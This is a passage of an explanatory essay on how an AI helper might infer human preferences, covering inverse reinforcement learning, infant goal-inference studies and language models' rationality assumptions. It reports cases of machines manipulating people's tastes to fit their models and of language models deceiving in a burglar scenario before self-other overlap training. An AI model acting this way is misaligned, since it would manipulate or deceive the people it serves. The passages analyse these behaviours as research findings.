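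It is less informative about an agent that must also learn the planner. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct human model would identify the reward uniquely. They also measure the model's error at the person's true reward function, which such an agent doesn't know. The agent can check only whether the planner and reward function it has inferred predict behaviour together, and by Theorem 1 they can do so perfectly even when both are wrong.

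*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each of the standard human models can tolerate. The assumption that people are optimal tolerates none. If a person takes every action sometimes, and the best actions most often, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, even if the person's errors follow a different pattern. To rank all policies correctly, though, the observer can be wrong only about β. Neither result covers a dieter who wants fruit but orders cake on four evenings out of five, because the dieter's best action isn't the most frequent one.

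None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor in general. In the earlier café example, an observer who assumed γ = 0.9 couldn't tell a walk worth 9 from a worthless walk followed by cake worth 10. Suppose the walk is in fact worth 9 to the person, their γ is 0.5, and they could instead stay at home with a film worth 7. They should go out. But if a helper has inferred that they go for the cake, and later learns the correct γ, it will value the outing at only 5 and recommend the film.

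This analysis counts an inferred reward function as either right or wrong. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how wrong it is and conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also criticise the distance measure that Hong and colleagues use. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for cake is very close to −0.01, but a helper would serve cake under the first and not under the second.

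Experiments with simulated people also suggest caution. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that irrational behaviour can make rewards easier to infer, provided that the observer knows what kind of irrationality it is. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see the larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the two are about equally good. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also describes reward inference as brittle when the human model is wrong. Like Shah and colleagues' first algorithm, its method relies on tasks with known rewards.

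These results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate look for guarantees while Hong and colleagues test a few natural biases. The milder cases may be the ones that matter for a helper that only suggests meals, but a helper that overrides vetoes needs something closer to a guarantee.

### Changing the person to fit the model

A machine can also make its human model fit better by changing the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising as a mild example. A system shows people adverts, they buy the product, and the system concludes that they really like it. Drugs or coercive brain surgery would be extreme examples.

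They analyse this by giving the machine a choice at the start. It can leave a person alone to rationally pursue their real reward function R, or it can choose another reward function and make the person pursue that one perfectly. As with the third button in Armstrong's puzzle, the person's behaviour doesn't show whether the intervention has changed their tastes or forced them to act against R, but here the machine decides whether to intervene.

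Suppose the machine is 95% sure that the person wants R throughout, and gives 5% to the idea that their tastes really change. Left alone, the person gets 50 units of reward. The machine looks for a new goal that is very easy to achieve and doesn't interfere much with R. It finds one that would bring 100 units if the person's tastes really change, while leaving 48 units by the standard of R. Intervening is worth

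0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 48 = 50.6

so the machine intervenes, although it thinks that this is probably against the person's wishes. If the person isn't fully rational, it doesn't even need the 5%. It can gain by turning them into a perfect maximiser of R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument for disobedience.

They define *overriding* as putting a person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret according to R. This definition captures the extreme cases, but they admit that a machine also counts as overriding someone if it fails to make that person perfectly rational. Their formalism has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that would distinguish help from interference. The definition also depends on R, so a machine with the wrong reward function will fail to recognise when it is manipulating someone.

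In a standard assistance game, θ is fixed from the start, so a machine can't gain by changing it. This protects the dieter only if the human model can account for the machine's influence on choices. Suppose a helper moves the cake next to the front door, and the dieter's orders rise from 80% of evenings to 95%. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the inferred advantage of cake over fruit rises from 1.4 to 2.9. A helper that relied on this model would conclude that the dieter likes cake even more than it had thought, and that moving the cake was a good idea. A brain-like agent may well predict the effect of moving the cake very accurately, but it would still need a normative assumption to treat the extra orders as temptation rather than convenience.

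*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that teaching people a particular model of preference shifted the preferences they expressed towards that model. This can make human feedback easier to interpret, and it is not objectionable when the model is good. But an agent that taught people to conform to a bad human model would also see its predictions improve, and might take this as evidence that the model had been right.

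### Two replies and what they cost

Keeping the machine uncertain about e is one way to protect the person. If the machine gives equal probability to each of the three rows in the table, acting at once is worth 4 on average and deferring is worth 5.3, so it defers. But if the second row is true, the person loses 4 units on every plan when the machine defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more harm when the machine has more options to choose from.

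The machine also has to stay uncertain. If it learns about e from other sources, it may eventually put the probability of the second row above 2/3, rightly or wrongly. Designers could prevent it from learning about e, but a helper that can't learn how often the dieter slips would be of little use.

The alternative is to fix part of the human model by hand, such as by requiring e to be at most 0.1. If the person blocks 40% of plans, the share of bad plans must then be between 0.375 and 0.4. Deferring is worth at least 4.9 and acting at once loses at least 1.25, so the machine always defers here. But this can harm people whose e is above the limit. If every plan is good but someone mistakenly blocks 40% of them, the machine will infer that more than a third of its plans are bad and may give up things the person would have valued.

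Programmers of a brain-like agent would also have to specify what counts as a veto. A physical switch is easy to specify, but most objections are speech or gestures, which the agent represents somewhere in its unlabelled world-model. The dieter may also say on Monday "don't bring me cake on Thursday, whatever I tell you then", and on Thursday "ignore what I said and bring the cake". At least one of these is a mistake, and a limit on e doesn't determine which one the helper should obey.

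## How infants and adults infer goals

Most people who heard the dieter give both instructions would have an opinion about which one to obey, and many of them would agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often judge each other irrational, and that these judgements often match. By their theorem, behaviour alone can't explain this, so people must share some normative assumptions. If psychologists could identify these assumptions, designers might copy them, or check whether an agent had learned them by itself. Infants are useful to study first because nobody has yet explained to them what people want.

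### A jump over nothing

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. An infant who has watched one kind of event several times tends to look longer at a new event that they didn't expect.

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, applied this method to goals. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen that movement before. Other infants, who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no clear expectation.

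These results suggest that infants assume an agent will pursue its goal by whichever available means takes the least effort (the *efficient-action assumption*). If the small circle's goal is to reach the large one, this assumption explains why it jumps over the barrier and predicts that it will move in a straight line once the barrier is gone. A circle that jumps for no reason doesn't fit the assumption, so infants have no basis for predicting how it will move.

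Infants' expectation that people act efficiently can be stronger than some of their knowledge of how bodies move. A review, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, describes a study in which 6- to 8-month-olds saw two odd ways of getting an object. In one, the person first moved other things away needlessly. In the other, an arm snaked around an obstacle as no real arm could. The infants looked longer when the person moved things needlessly.

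Looking times are an indirect measure, and psychologists have long argued about how to interpret them. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues analysed 76 published and unpublished studies in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (2024) and found that infants respond both to events that look new and to events that break an expectation. The barrier experiment separates these two responses fairly well, because the event that broke the expectation was the one that looked familiar.

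### Inferring value from effort

An observer who assumes an agent acts efficiently can also infer how much the agent wants something. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with 80 infants to test whether they make this inference.

In the first experiment, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but turned back from a medium one. For a second target, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. The character then stood on level ground, equally far from both targets, and went to one of them. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and for 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. They couldn't have relied on how often the character approached each target or how long its jumps took, because these were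 the same for both.

The second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and the third with gaps of different width. The averages were 30.9 versus 27.1 seconds for the ramps, and 23.1 versus 17.5 seconds for the gaps. Effort can explain all three results, but height, distance or steepness alone can't. Individual infants varied a great deal around these group averages, so the experiments don't show that every ten-month-old makes the inference.

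Infants consider danger as well as effort when they infer what someone prefers. In *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), a character jumped over trenches of different depths to reach different goals. The jumps were physically identical and never failed, yet infants of 12 to 15 months expected the character to prefer the goal it had risked a deeper fall to reach.

### The naive utility calculus

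Liu and colleagues explain their results with a model called the *naive utility calculus*. It assumes that an agent tries to maximize

utility = reward of the goal − cost of the action

and that the observer works backwards from the agent's choices to the rewards, using Bayes' rule. If turning back is worth 0, noisy rationality gives

P(jump) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward − cost)))

Suppose jumping the low, medium and high barriers reduces the agent's utility by 1, 2 and 3, β is 2, and each target is worth either 1.5 or 2.5 to the agent, with equal probability. For the first target, the agent jumped the low barrier and refused the medium one. If the target is worth 1.5, each of these choices has probability 0.73, so the probability of both is 0.53. If it is worth 2.5, the choices have probabilities 0.95 and 0.27, so the probability of both is 0.26. The observer should therefore be 68% confident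 that the first target is worth 1.5. The same arithmetic gives 68% confidence that the second target is worth 2.5. When both targets are equally easy to reach, the observer should expect the agent to choose the second one 63% of the time.

This calculation is also evidence against the flipped planner, which prefers worse options. With β = −2, an agent would be more likely to jump the medium barrier than the low one to reach the same target. The observed choices for each target are about seven times less probable under this planner than under β = 2, whatever the target is worth. But the flipped planner fits equally well if the agent also enjoys effort, because reversing the signs of β, the rewards and the costs together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The efficient-action assumption therefore also includes the assumption that effort is a cost, which rules out the flipped planner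 as the known rewards do in Shah and colleagues' mazes. This assumption is usually true of people, though some, including some marathon runners, enjoy effort.

The dieter's effort could provide evidence that a record of their orders leaves out. If the dieter walks half an hour in the rain for cake, the observer should conclude that cake is worth a lot to them. If the dieter takes a longer route home to avoid the café, as Beth did with the donut shop, the effort is evidence that they value the diet. But when cake and fruit are on the same counter, they take the same effort to get, and an observer using the calculus again concludes that the dieter prefers whatever they usually order.

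### How adults interpret a detour

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested models of this kind on adults. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with a wall and up to three marked goals. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each goal was at various points along the path. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted its route from a new starting point.

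All the planning models used noisy rationality, but they differed in how they could explain a detour. Baker and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that involves no planning and takes the goal to be whatever the alien last moved towards. The table gives each one's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Explanation of a detour | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
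|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, with one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A change of goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| An extra goal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simple rule, no planning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best planning model matched people's judgements very closely in every experiment. The simple rule did almost as well in the first two, so most of those judgements don't require much reasoning. But the rule failed in cases where the alien went around a wall that had a gap in it. People doubted that the alien was heading for the goal just beyond the gap, because it would have taken the short cut. The rule uses only the latest move, so it can't account for this.

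The top row is the most relevant to the dieter. Random error was the worst explanation of people's judgements in all three experiments. When the alien's path bent, people tended to infer that it had changed its mind or had something to do on the way, rather than that it had made a mistake. An observer who treated the dieter in this way would say that on Monday the dieter wanted to be slim and on Thursday the dieter wanted cake, and would see no lapse. The behaviour of Armstrong's three-button agent could be interpreted in the same way.

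People recognise lapses in real life, so they must also have assumptions about things like hunger, drunkenness and tiredness, none of which affects a dot in a maze. They also adjust these assumptions easily. In the second experiment, participants read that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The β that best fitted their judgements was lower than before, though Baker and colleagues note that the task was also harder.

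### Innate or learned?

Psychologists disagree about where the efficient-action assumption comes from. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi et al., 2023) contrasts several accounts. One is that infants have a unified set of abstract concepts about agents, including efficiency. Another is that their understanding develops piece by piece from their own experience of acting.

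Three-month-olds can't yet reach for things and pick them up, so studying them can help test whether infants need this experience to understand other people's reaching. Experimenters can give them some of it with "sticky mittens", which pick up a toy on contact. *Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2023) reviews two decades of findings that seem to conflict. After training with the mittens, these infants expect other people to reach efficiently and for particular objects, but in some conditions they expect this without any training.

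Seeing that a reach makes something happen may affect how infants interpret it. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 152 three-month-olds efficient and inefficient reaches. The infants looked longer at the inefficient ones when the hand changed an object on contact, but not when the hand just picked the object up or when the change happened at a distance and after a delay. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023), infants of the same age also learned from examples whether a person was reaching for an object or for a place, but they made no such inference about passive movements.

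So infants don't need to reach for things themselves to expect others to reach efficiently. Even the effect of the mittens may not depend on infants moving their own arms. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, point out that training also gives infants more information about causes and effects. But three-month-olds have spent many hours watching people, and none of these experiments rules out that they learned the assumption that way, so its origins remain open.

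Where infants get the assumption that people take short paths to their goals affects what the programmers of a brain-like agent would have to do. If infants learn it by watching, the agent might learn it too, since people mostly do take short paths and a good predictor would pick up that pattern. If it is innate, programmers might have to supply it. If it comes from infants' own experience of acting, the agent would have to apply information about its own planning to people.

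### The infants' tasks given to neural networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned the infant experiments into a test for machines. The benchmark uses short videos of simple shapes moving around a grid. Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 background episodes for training, all with the expected ending, and trained three neural networks only to predict what happens next. In each test episode, a network saw eight clips of an agent's behaviour and then two possible endings. It passed if its prediction error was larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50%.

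| What the network should expect | Simple network, predicts actions | Recurrent network, predicts actions | Recurrent network, predicts video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the object it chose before | 26% | 48% | 48% |
| The agent takes an efficient path | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| An agent that made needless detours may make more | 74% | 57% | 50% |
| The agent fetches a key when a barrier blocks its goal | 47% | 57% | 63% |

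All three networks learned about efficient paths almost perfectly, but none learned that agents prefer particular objects. The recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever object it had chosen the eight times before. The simple network did worse than chance because it treated the agent's goal as a location, which made its predictions wrong when the objects swapped places.

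The third row is closest to our problem. The recurrent networks predicted efficient paths even for an agent that had just made repeated needless detours. They had learned a rule about paths that was right for most agents, but they barely used the evidence that a particular agent departed from it. A helper with this fault would keep predicting that the dieter would act on the vow, however often the dieter ordered cake.

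These were small networks from 2021, so their scores are weak evidence of what a modern system could do. They show that a system can learn from prediction that agents act efficiently without learning that agents want things. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead uses a hand-built model of agents' preferences and planning.

Infants don't pass every task either. Stojnić and colleagues showed the benchmark to 11-month-olds over video calls, in two experiments with 26 and 58 infants. In both, infants looked longer when an agent went to a new object and when an efficient agent took a needless detour. In the second, they showed no reliable sign of attributing a preference to one agent rather than another, or of expecting an agent to choose something else when its favourite object was out of reach. A helper needs to learn the preferences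 of particular people, and 11-month-olds may still find such preferences hard to follow in a video of moving shapes.

### Shared assumptions can be wrong

The correlation of 0.97 in Baker and colleagues' mazes measures how well the model agrees with people, not whether people are right, because the dot they judge has no actual desires. Testing accuracy requires cases where people's judgements about others imply something that researchers can check.

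*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of data that suggest a systematic error. The first comes from a 2017 study by Jern and colleagues, in which participants ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet alone over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with a model that assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was still at least 0.90.

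The second set contains people's own choices in thousands of pairs of gambles. These choices correlated at only 0.48 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. So people seem to interpret others as nearly rational while choosing rather differently themselves. The comparison is loose, since choosing sweets doesn't involve probabilities, and someone who takes a safe $50 over a gamble that pays $60 on average needn't be making a mistake. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), which Liu and colleagues also cite, provides more direct evidence. People underestimated how much risk affected others' choices, whether those others were seeking risk or avoiding it.

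Other errors come from the observer's own state. In an *empathy gap*, people misjudge the strength of a feeling they don't currently have, or assume that others share a feeling they do have. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym whether thirst or hunger would trouble hikers lost without food or water more. People who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst than people who were about to start. In the *curse of knowledge*, people similarly fail to set aside what they know. In an experiment by Newton (1990), people tapped out the rhythms of familiar songs and expected listeners to recognise about half of them, but the listeners recognised only 2.5%. A friend who has just had lunch may underestimate how much the cake tempts the dieter, and a friend who knows all about nutrition may overestimate how much the dieter knows.

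People don't always explain behavior in the same way. Joan Miller (1984) asked Americans and Hindus in India to explain good and bad things that people they knew had done. American adults referred more to the person's character, and Indian adults more to the circumstances. Young children in the two countries differed much less, so people probably learn at least part of how they explain others' behavior. When a dieter eats cake, one observer might say he is weak-willed and another might point out that the host kept offering it, so they might try to help him in different ways.

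People can also agree on all the facts and disagree about what is rational, as they do over the Allais paradox, where many people make a pair of choices that breaks a standard axiom of decision theory. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people written arguments for and against the axiom. Most of those who had broken it stood by their choices, even after reading the case for it. Whether an observer sees this as a persistent mistake or a considered preference depends on whether the observer accepts the axiom.

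A designer should treat these failures differently from one another. The thirsty gym-goers and Newton's tappers made wrong forecasts, and an agent that predicts people well would learn not to copy them. Most people would probably drop such forecasts themselves once they saw the results. But no forecast could settle the argument over the Allais paradox, so the agent would have to choose whose standard to use or leave the question open.

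### "That was a mistake"

On Friday morning, the dieter says that eating cake on Thursday was a mistake. This seems to be the information the helper needed, because it explicitly separates what the dieter wants from the dieter's error.

The theorem also covers speech, because speech is behaviour. Suppose the helper starts out thinking that the dieter is equally likely to really want the diet or the cake. It assumes that a person who wanted the diet would call the cake a mistake 80% of the time, and that a person who wanted the cake would do so 20% of the time, out of guilt or politeness. If the dieter then calls the cake a mistake, the probability of the diet rises from 50% to 80%. If the helper assumed the opposite percentages, the same remark would lower it to 20%. Counting how often the dieter says such things can't show which assumption is correct, because the count doesn't reveal what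 the dieter wanted on each occasion. To learn from the remark, the helper has to assume that people who call something a mistake usually did want something else.

That assumption fails in some common situations, though it is sensible and nearly everyone makes it. People call a decision a mistake only because it turned out badly, such as a bet at good odds that lost. They also say it to please the listener. They may also misjudge themselves, because the empathy gap applies to their own past and future selves as well as to other people. The dieter isn't hungry on Friday morning and may no longer appreciate how much the cake mattered on Thursday night. The dieter may have been just as bad that night at imagining Friday's regret.

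A helper could trust the dieter's remarks more when the dieter backs them with effort. If the dieter calls the cake a mistake and then starts taking the longer way home, the detour supports the remark under the efficient-action assumption. If nothing changes after fifty such remarks, they may be a polite habit, but the dieter may also be sincere and unable to act on them. Most people who know someone with an addiction would hesitate to rule out the second explanation.

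### What language models expect of people

Language models learn from a vast amount of testimony, including many descriptions of what people wanted and where they went wrong. One might hope this would give them a realistic view of human error.

Liu and colleagues tested several models from 2024 on 9,831 of the gambling problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of picking the higher average payoff, but at only 0.61 with people's actual choices. More capable models tended to predict more rational choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational ones, which were closer to what the humans had chosen. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities.

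Liu and colleagues suggest that training text is partly to blame, because editors remove mistakes from articles and books. People may also describe others as more rational than they are, and a model that learns from those descriptions would learn the same error.

Newer models show related tendencies. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), language models replaced the participants in business experiments such as demand forecasting. They reproduced the direction of human biases, but on average their decisions were closer to the optimum than people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering choose the option with the highest expected gain unless their instructions say otherwise. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also finds systematic differences between models' risky choices and people's, and advises caution in using models to simulate people.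 But what a model chooses may differ from what it predicts other people will choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models' own choices fit utility maximization, yet notes that models have become better at predicting human behaviour. Centaur, which was trained on millions of real choices, had already shown one way to make such predictions.

Training can probably correct the models' tendency to predict overly rational choices, because people's actual choices show which forecasts were wrong. The models' inferences about what people want are harder to correct. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the task with the sweets, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. Training it to agree with people's judgements would therefore hardly change its ranking, even if people are wrong to assume so much rationality in each other.

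## Assuming that the person is built like the agent

A brain-like agent already has a complete planner of its own, which it could use to interpret people. It would imagine itself in the dieter's place and ask what it would have to want to order the cake. The philosopher Robert Gordon proposed in 1986 that people understand each other in much this way, an idea known as *simulation theory*.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the agent sets the planner p equal to its own and searches for a reward function R such that p(R) = π. If the agent generally pursues what it wants, this assumption excludes the indifferent planner and the flipped planner, which picks the worst option. It doesn't exclude R_π, the reward function that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, so the agent also needs some limit on the goals it considers.

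### The goal that would have made you do it

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that work like this in two-player games where neither player knows the other's goal. Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and gives a probability for each possible move. Whenever the other player moves, the agent goes through three steps:

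1. It gives the network the game as the other player sees it, with the two goals swapped.
2. It adjusts the other player's unknown goal until the network gives a high probability to the move that the other player made.
3. It returns to its own position and chooses a move, using this goal as its guess.

The agent needs no separate model of the other player, because the network in all three steps is its own.

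In one game, twelve coins of three colours lie on a grid, and each player has a secret colour. At the end, both players get the same reward, which is the squared number of coins collected in one player's colour, plus the squared number in the other player's colour, minus the squared number in the third colour. A player who knows only their own colour can't tell which of the other two helps and which harms. Raileanu and colleagues' agents learned to collect more of the helpful colour than the harmful one. Agents that instead learned to predict the other player's next move were right about half the time, but they collected the two colours equally often.

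In a second game, players competed for scarce ingredients, and the agents that used themselves as a model of others won 75–80% of the time, while their rivals won 15–20%. The advantage was smaller in a third game, where one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. In that game, an agent can put itself in its partner's place only after it has learned both roles. Across the three games, the agents correctly inferred the other player's goal and kept that answer until the end in about 60–80% of episodes.

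The conditions were favourable, because there were only three colours, four recipes or five doors to choose from, and the players had similar networks and learned in the same games. Raileanu and colleagues leave the case where the other player differs from the self to future work.

They also told each agent where the other player was. A brain-like agent first has to find the people in its world-model, and it can't identify them by movement alone, because an apple rolling off a table moves too. *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses the agent's own planner for this step as well. The program tries to predict a scene as if something in it perceived, valued and chose roughly as the agent does. It fits neural network weights under a penalty that grows with the squared difference between those weights and the agent's own.

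In an experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, the observer was an agent that had learned to collect food on a grid. It then watched another agent that had learned to walk to one edge, together with a decoy that moved at random. After 35 episodes, the observer could play the edge game almost as well as the agent it had watched, so it had evidently modelled that agent and ignored the decoy. The penalty softens the assumption that the two agents are built alike by letting them differ somewhat. But Kuhn and colleagues set the penalty's strength by hand, and they haven't tested how well the method works when the two agents have different architectures.

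### Self–other overlap in language models

Some researchers want an AI to use the same internal representations for itself and for others, hoping it will then treat others better. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried this on three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. In their test scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. Both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

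They then trained each model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether "you" or "Bob" is planning the theft and receives the advice. The training reduced the squared difference between the model's activations in one layer for the two prompts. The table gives the share of deceptive answers. In the treasure hunt, which wasn't part of the training, the model can mislead a competitor about where something valuable is.

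| Model | Before | Asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The models still distinguished themselves from Bob. In a separate test of where Bob believes an object to be, the two smaller models answered perfectly and the largest was right 95% of the time. But the evidence comes from a few very short stories, and the smallest model's honesty did not carry over to the treasure hunt at all. Kuhn and colleagues also object that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on finding the right representations of self and other.

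The prompt states what Bob wants, so none of this involves inferring preferences. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest extending the overlap to the preferences of an AI and its user. This could make inference worse if the AI came to assume that its user wants whatever the AI wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar point about the machine that learns to want coffee for itself.

### Simulation without sympathy

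The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that a brain like ours produces empathy by default. An agent can't experience every situation, so its value function has to generalize from situations it has been in to similar ones. Its world-model represents "I eat cake" and "the dieter eats cake" with much of the same activity. The agent should therefore give the dieter's eating cake some of the value it gives its own, even if its reward function is entirely selfish.

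Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that the spillover would happen but wouldn't last. Tofu and feta look alike, and a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time. After one bite, the child's feelings about the two are unrelated. Similarly, suppose the critic assigns a value of 10 to the agent eating cake and, through spillover, 2 to the dieter eating cake. When the dieter eats a slice, the agent's reward is 0, so the critic lowers its estimate for the dieter. If each correction halves the error, that estimate falls below 0.1 after five slices.

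A commenter answered that among social animals the welfare of others often does predict one's own, so the critic would be right to keep assigning value to it. Byrnes was not persuaded, pointing out that he was forbidden to drive throughout childhood but started without hesitation once he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for not being motivated by their parents' well-being, even while depending on them. The commenter maintained that being nice is beneficial in nearly every environment. That may be true for people, who need each other all their lives, but it gives little reassurance about an agent that could do without the people it serves.

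In their other experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues trained a simulated agent for overlap while it still earned reward for luring a partner into a trap. It came to behave much like an honest agent. Pressure for overlap can therefore outweigh a selfish reward while the training applies both. The experiment didn't test whether the honesty would survive if the pressure stopped and the agent kept learning from the reward, which is the situation Byrnes describes.

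Byrnes accepts that people simulate each other, and that the overlap in concepts is stable, because a single concept of cake is useful for predicting everyone who eats it. He denies only that simulating others makes people kind, since a torturer may be very good at imagining what the victim feels. Byrnes suspects that people's kindness depends on specific innate mechanisms that reward sympathy and approval.

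An agent could therefore keep using itself as a model of people, whatever it felt about them. Learning would correct this model too, but only where the model led to wrong predictions.

### Fifty now or a hundred later

Suppose a person can have 50 now or 100 in ten steps, and takes the 50. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later sum is worth

100 × 0.9¹⁰ = 34.9

and they chose well. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value the later sum at

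100 × 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4

and would have waited. When it puts itself in the person's place, it finds only two explanations. Either the person made a mistake, or they don't really want the 100.

If the agent decides that choosing the 50 was a mistake, it may try to help by putting the 50 out of reach, which leaves the person 15.1 worse off by their own standard. If it decides that the choice was sound, it has to lower its estimate of the later prize to at most 50 / 0.904 = 55.3. It would then advise the person to swap that prize for another worth 60 with the same delay, although the person values the original at 100. An agent more impatient than the person would err in the opposite direction. If its factor were 0.9 and the person chose to wait, it would infer that the later prize is worth at least 143.

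This problem could not arise among Raileanu and colleagues' agents, because all of them had a discount factor of 0.99.

More observation would help here. The person will wait six steps for the 100 but not seven, while the agent expects them to wait as many as 68. After enough wrong forecasts, an agent that can adjust its model might treat the discount factor as another unknown and infer it along with the goal. Its forecasts would then be right, but they wouldn't show whether the person's impatience is a defect. An agent that takes itself as the standard of good planning will call every difference a defect.

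The dieter is worse off than the hikers, because the agent may never have been hungry. It imagines itself at the cake counter with a vow to keep, finds the cake easy to refuse, and concludes that anyone who orders cake must want it. The thirsty gym-goers made a similar mistake about the hikers, but they could remember not being thirsty.

### The same design with different settings

The agent could instead assume that people share its architecture but not its settings. A person would then also have an innate reward function and a value function learned from it by the same kind of process, but their drives, patience and experience could differ from the agent's. This assumption constrains the person's settings less than assuming that the person is just like the agent, but it still specifies what each setting does.

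This assumption rules out all three of the degenerate pairs that a preference for simplicity could not. It excludes the indifferent pair because a learner of this kind responds to rewards, and the anti-greedy pair because the critic keeps the plans that score well. It also excludes the greedy pair because an innate reward function can't contain R_π, since the genome can't refer to a bad day at work or a particular sister.

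Under this assumption, a person's history is also evidence of why they want something. If the dieter began to want prinsesstårta after the first bite, an innate liking for sweet and fatty food is probably the reason. If the desire began when an admired colleague praised the cake, a social drive is more likely. Every order the dieter has placed since might fit both explanations.

How far we can trust this reasoning depends on whether Byrnes is right about the brain and on the reward function that the programmers write for the agent. If they give it no drive like hunger, the agent would know that people have innate rewards but couldn't tell from its own what they are.

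### Response times and brain recordings

Choices can mislead an observer even about someone who always picks what looks better at the moment. Suppose that on six evenings out of ten cake looks better than fruit by 1 unit, and on the other four fruit looks better by 3. This person usually orders cake, even though fruit looks better by 0.6 units on average.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, note that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices like these without assuming how the noise is distributed, and prove that response times can replace that assumption. As in Xing's data on angles, people tend to decide faster when one option is far ahead, so this person would hesitate over the cake and order fruit at once. Roughly, an observer may conclude that someone prefers cake if their quick orders of cake outnumber their quick orders of fruit, whatever cutoff the observer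 uses for "quick". The standard models of noisy choice in economics and psychology always produce data that meet this condition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise is also symmetric, the observer can even use response times to infer preferences between pairs of options they haven't seen the person choose between.

This removes an assumption about noise but keeps the assumption that people choose what looks better to them, so it doesn't rule out the flipped planner. Response times may also mislead when someone lapses. If the dieter grabs the cake without thinking, the method treats the speed as a sign of a strong preference.

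Brain recordings could in principle reveal more. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. *Black-box* access gives only the agent's policy, which by Theorem 1 isn't enough to infer its preferences. *White-box* access also shows its internal mechanism, and *structured* white-box access also shows what the parts of that mechanism stand for.

A shared architecture could supply the labels that a brain recording lacks. If the observer knows that the brain contains a critic, they can look for activity that rises when a plan promises reward and changes after a surprise. If they find the right signal, they could learn far more about what Alice wants in her poker game with Bob than her call reveals. If she wants money, her critic's estimate should rise when Bob turns over a losing hand, and if she wants Bob, it should fall.

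### Which number is the preference?

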